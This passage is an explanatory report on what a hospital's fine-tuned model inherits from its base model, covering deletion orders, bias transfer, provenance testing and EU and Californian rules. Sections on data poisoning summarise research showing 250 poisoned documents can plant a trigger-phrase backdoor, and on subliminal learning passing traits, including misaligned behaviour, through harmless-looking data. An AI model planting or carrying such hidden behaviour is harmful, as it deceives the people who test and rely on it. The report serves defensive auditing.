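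If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the developer could retrain the model. Small models have an advantage here, because a hospital that can retrain one in minutes has little justification for keeping a version trained on unlawfully used data.

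The opinion lists unlearning and output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to individuals, and leaves it to regulators to judge whether they are adequate in each case. Because unlearned material often returns, a regulator should ask for tests after further fine-tuning, especially if the developer plans to release the weights.

A hospital in the EU also has duties when it uses another company's model. If the model retains personal data, the hospital should make an appropriate check that the developer did not obtain the data unlawfully. The EDPB mentions looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. With a hosted model, the hospital may have little information beyond the developer's public summary.

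### US orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required some companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. The FTC also announced a 2021 settlement that required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models it had built from users' photos. The legal article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how regulators and litigants have since sought the remedy in a wider range of cases.

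The FTC now seems less keen on requiring deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote one of its commissioners describing such deletions as "more extreme measures". That day, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, and did not require anyone to delete anything. *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted three million photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. This was twelve years after it received the photos, and Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

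Deleting a model removes its faults along with everything else it learned. That may be reasonable for a face-recognition model built from photos the company should never have had. But an order with the Cambridge Analytica wording could force a developer to delete a foundation model trained on trillions of tokens because of a few thousand records.

### Who can correct a pretrained model

Whether users of a pretrained model can fix an error depends on the kind of correction and on who holds the weights. The argument for training in-house is that these users can neither find the cause of an error nor fix it.

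| Correction | Developer | Holder of open weights | User of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the pretraining data and retrain | Yes, at great expense | No | No |
| Fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Only if the service offers it |
| Unlearn or edit weights | Yes | Yes, on its own copy | No |
| Add instructions, documents or filters | Yes, on its own service | Yes | Yes, around its own use |
| Correct the model for everyone | Yes if hosted, no for copies already downloaded | No | No |

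The developer can do the most to correct a fault, but retraining a large model for each complaint would be far too expensive. More realistically, it can contain the fault now and leave the data that caused it out of its next model. If the developer hosts the model, every customer gets the correction at once, though a change to the weights could also alter behaviour that the hospital had already tested.

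A holder of open weights can make lasting changes to its own copy of a model, but fine-tuning may hide an inherited fault without removing it. A proper check of whether unlearning worked compares the result with a model retrained without the suspect data, and the holder cannot do this without the original training data. A fully open model includes that data, but the holder usually cannot afford the retraining.

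Users of a hosted service cannot fix a fault in the model, but they can work around it, which is enough for many clinical errors. If a hosted model treats asthma as protective, the hospital can override its score for asthmatic patients, just as it could with its own neural network. If the model gives an outdated dose, the hospital can supply the current dose in the prompt, which would probably be quicker and safer than editing a language model of its own.

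A patient who wants her record out of the model needs more than containment. A hospital that trained its own readmission model can delete her row from the training data, retrain, and let an auditor repeat the training run. If her record is in a hosted model, the hospital can forward her request to the developer, but it cannot remove the record or check that the developer has removed it.

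## What a fine-tuned local model inherits from its base

A hospital that cannot check or correct a hosted model might download an open-weight one and fine-tune it on 40,000 of its own discharge notes. The result would not be a locally trained system, even if the hospital kept the notes, the labels, the code, the random seed and a hash of the weights it downloaded, because it would hold the data for only the last and smallest stage of training.

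| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Can the hospital's records settle it? |
|---|---|
| The readmission label counts returns on all 30 days | Yes, from the raw fields |
| Fine-tuning on these notes turned the downloaded weights into the final ones | Yes, if an auditor repeats the fine-tuning |
| The fine-tuning data did not include a certain patient's note | Yes |
| No stage of training used her note | No, because the base model's developer may have had a copy |
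| The base model's training data did not include MIMIC-IV | No |
| No phrase triggers hidden behaviour | No |

How much the open claims matter depends partly on how much of the base model's behaviour survives fine-tuning.

### Why fine-tuning leaves some behaviour unchanged

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a simple linear model. In a logistic regression, each patient contributes

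gradient = (*p* − *y*) × *x*

where *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the label and *x* is the list of facts about the patient. If a fact is 0 for every patient in the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its weight is always 0, so the weight never moves.

Suppose the base model adds 1.5 to the log-odds of readmission for patients with sickle-cell disease, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 40,000 patients, none of whom has the disease. After fine-tuning, the weight is still 1.5. The first patient with the disease, whose predicted risk would be 20% without that weight, gets a prediction of 53%. A language model uses the same weights for many inputs, so fine-tuning can also change its behaviour on inputs that the new data don't cover, but nothing in the data pushes that behaviour towards the right answer.

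Salman and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, trained base models on the result, and fine-tuned them on other image collections with no squares. Adding a square to a test photo still caused more errors than it did in models with a clean base. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change every layer of the network instead of only the last. Adding squares to random fine-tuning photos removed the effect, but only when every layer could change.

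A bias that nobody had planted also carried over to fine-tuned models. Ordinary ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Models fine-tuned from them on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball category, were still sensitive to yellow circles, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 were not.

### How much bias comes from the base

More fine-tuning data can overwrite some of these biases. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one base model to tell men from women in photos, which gave it a strong bias towards using gender. They trained other base models on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned all of them on 1,024 photos to recognise 11 attributes, such as earrings. The gendered base made the final model more biased than the other bases did for four of the 11 attributes, and bags under the eyes were the worst case. For that attribute,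 the choice of base mattered until there were about 4,096 fine-tuning photos. Changing the mix of men and women in the fine-tuning photos could also nearly halve a bias without reducing accuracy.

Studies of text classifiers find that the fine-tuning data affect bias more than the base model does. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning did little to reduce it in the finished classifier. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) got similar results on the same two tasks in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict people's occupations from 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic comments among 130,000 from Wikipedia. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of the final bias than bias in BERT did.

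Correcting the fine-tuning data was harder than this suggests. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies made no difference, although deleting 75 words closely associated with gender helped. In the comments, deleting mentions of groups, such as the word "gay", reduced bias only in a version of the model with no pretraining. Baksi and colleagues suspect that BERT had already learned from abusive text to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. This fits the linear argument better than their paper's title, because deleting the word from the fine-tuning data leaves nothing there to correct what the base learned.

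Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached the opposite conclusion about general-purpose assistants. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times each, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how tightly models group together, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping is tight. The two bases also differ in architecture, so the stronger grouping by base may not come from pretraining data alone. But Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people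 had fine-tuned.

These findings are compatible if fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviour its data cover. The classifiers learned one narrow task from many labelled examples, whereas instruction data contain little about most cognitive biases. If a hospital fine-tuned a readmission model on 40,000 labelled notes, most of the model's errors on common kinds of patient would therefore probably come from the hospital's own data, including errors from patterns like the one for asthma. An assistant that drafts letters would probably keep more of its base model's behaviour, even if the hospital fine-tuned it just as carefully.

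A hospital that only writes instructions for a model does not change the model's weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, compared models' original biases with their biases after prompting. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in a test of whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias did so consistently across models and tasks.

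### How few poisoned documents are enough

Someone can also plant a fault in a base model by putting documents on the web that developers collect as training data. If the fault is a backdoor, it stays hidden until its trigger phrase appears, so the hospital's model could pass every local test and still contain it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' usual assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on clean text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

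The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size that Souly and colleagues tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training tokens, a corpus the size of Apertus's would require 15 billion poisoned tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model as large as Apertus, but the number needed did not rise with model size in these tests.

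In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A hospital that buys labelled examples from a contractor therefore cannot rely on its own clean notes to dilute any poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning on clean notes might not remove a backdoor either. The hospital's notes would almost certainly not contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in them would directly teach the model to ignore it. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training developers normally do before release, and earlier studies were inconclusive.

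### Why sampling the corpus does not settle the matter

If the base is fully open, the hospital can inspect its pretraining data. Suppose the corpus has a billion documents, of which 250 are bad, and an auditor reads a random million. The expected number of bad documents in the sample is 0.25, and the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − *e*^−0.25 ≈ 22%

The auditor would miss all 250 bad documents about 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to sample 12 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take about 100 years of full-time work, and the auditor would also have to recognise a bad document when reading it.

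A clean sample is weak evidence that a corpus is clean. If the auditor reads a million documents and finds nothing wrong, the corpus could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, contain about 3,000 bad ones, twelve times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

Software can check all one billion documents, but a filter that wrongly flags one good document in 1,000 would produce about a million false alarms and at most 250 correct ones. A full search works much better when the auditor knows exactly what to look for. Thiel had hashes of known illegal images when he searched LAION-5B, but an auditor looking for a backdoor usually does not know the trigger.

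### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Reading every document would still not be enough if the harmful ones looked harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
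2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In many cases, the student named cats far more often than before. A preference for cats is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026).

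The proposed explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. When a model with the same starting weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights tend to move toward the teacher's, and it can acquire the preference as well.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal is in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies. Students still picked up 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor who read the lists one at a time would see nothing odd.

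The effect is fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student based on the open-weight model Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one used in fine-tuning. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before fine-tuning. Preferences for dolphins did not transfer, and neither did any preference the researchers tried with Llama 3.1.

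The effect also depends on the method used to fine-tune the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters, so a hospital should not count on full fine-tuning for protection.

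Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. Tang and colleagues tried many more combinations and found that transfer is possible but usually much weaker. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, and measured how much the preference had risen in those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
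|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A trait can also last through several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a Qwen model a preference for owls. Each copy then produced numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, which produced numbers to train another, and so on for ten generations. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never mentioned them. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three first teachers because those models produced plenty of usable data, so these rates may not be typical.

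When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation completely stopped mentioning owls, but its activations were still shifted toward the owl-loving teachers. An audit that used only one system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

Ordinary prose can also carry traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* reports that traits passed through faithful paraphrases in which a keyword search would find nothing, even when the text expressed the opposite of the trait.

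A hospital may fill gaps in its data with synthetic discharge notes. Traits pass most easily from the model that writes the notes to the model fine-tuned on them when both are copies of the same open-weight model. The risk is probably smaller when the two models are unrelated. The hospital can tell which case applies only if it recorded which model wrote the notes and knows which base that model was built on.

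### Records that link a model to its ancestors

A lineage record names the models and datasets a developer used to build a model. Each of those can have its own record, so together the records trace the model's ancestry. If someone discovers a fault in an early model, the owners of models built from it can learn that their models may be affected.

*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to trace inherited risks without provenance records. Wang and colleagues traced the descendants of PLIP, a model that links pathology images to text. PLIP's developers had trained it on Twitter posts and on 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a dataset later found to contain illegal images. Wang and colleagues found that the developers had not filtered rigorously for such images, though they do not show that any were among the 32,000. Twitter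 had also changed its rules on using its data.

At least four published medical models used PLIP, including one for breast cancer. Wang and colleagues had to find them by reading papers and documentation, which took more than two hours per model and over 60 hours in total. Someone who published one of those models could have followed every rule at the time and still not know about a problem discovered later.

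One proposal is a "unified model record", a file in a standard format that software can read. For the hospital's readmission model, it would name the exact version of the base, the fine-tuning dataset and any model that wrote part of the data. A central index would connect the records and alert the owners of descendant models when someone reports a problem. Programmers already have similar tools that warn them when a software package they use has a security flaw. An organization could keep private records that link to the public ones, so the hospital would not have to publish details of its model.

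The system had just over 50 records when Wang and colleagues described it, so most models were missing. The system also depends on developers declaring what they used. If the hospital received a warning, it would know that its base model has a fault, but it would still have to test whether the fault survived fine-tuning.

### Testing a model's ancestry

If a supplier says it built a model from scratch, the hospital can look for evidence of an undeclared base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights, starting from the presumption that developers trained them separately. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle one model's units to make many equally valid copies. If the two models are unrelated, the original should resemble the other model no more than the shuffled copies do. If the original is a closer match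 than all of 999 copies, the probability of that result for unrelated models is 1 in 1,000.

Fine-tuning does not easily hide the relationship between a model and its base. The test connected Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematical model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. But it would also connect two models that share an ancestor, so a positive result does not prove that one came from the other.

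*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs, so it could work on a hosted service. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect's output matches each of the others'. If the suspect matches Qwen, the possible parent, on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 480, Qwen is probably an ancestor, because such a gap would very rarely occur by chance.

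The tester has to think of the right base model to compare, and even then the result only identifies that base. It could expose a supplier that passes off a fine-tuned Qwen model as its own work, but it would not reveal Qwen's training data.

### When the law treats a fine-tuner as a developer

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the EU AI Act does not define how much fine-tuning makes someone responsible for a new model. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that uses more than this is presumed to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which makes the fine-tuner the provider.

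A hospital is very unlikely to reach that level. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters for three passes over 40,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the developer pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 40,000 times as much as the fine-tuning takes.

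If the hospital doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The hospital's fine-tuning would fall far below both. An organisation that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines show how the European Commission will enforce the law, but they do not bind the courts.

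California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold. It applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use (AGORA). *Civil Code section 3110* (Public.Law) defines this to include fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works or performs. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warns that the law could cover a vast number of businesses that build products on leading models.

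For ordinary fine-tuning, the two laws would treat the hospital as follows:

| What the hospital builds | Provider of a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act? | Developer under AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission score | No | No, because it generates no content |
| Drafting tool for its medical staff | No | No, because medical staff do not count as the public |
| Chatbot for patients | No | Yes, if the fine-tuning materially changes the system |

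The hospital could therefore have to publish a summary of its chatbot's training data while knowing very little about the data used to train the base model. AB 2013 does not require the base model's developer to send the hospital any information.

The EU does require this, and the base model's provider has to send the documentation without waiting for anyone to ask and keep it up to date. It must cover:

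- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable uses
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- the instructions and tools needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected and prepared them.

A detailed answer from the provider would help the hospital more than a public summary of training content, but the provider does not have to hand over the data or list every document. The exemption for free and open-source models applies only if the provider makes no money from the model and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. A hospital that fine-tunes an exempt model may receive nothing beyond the public summary.
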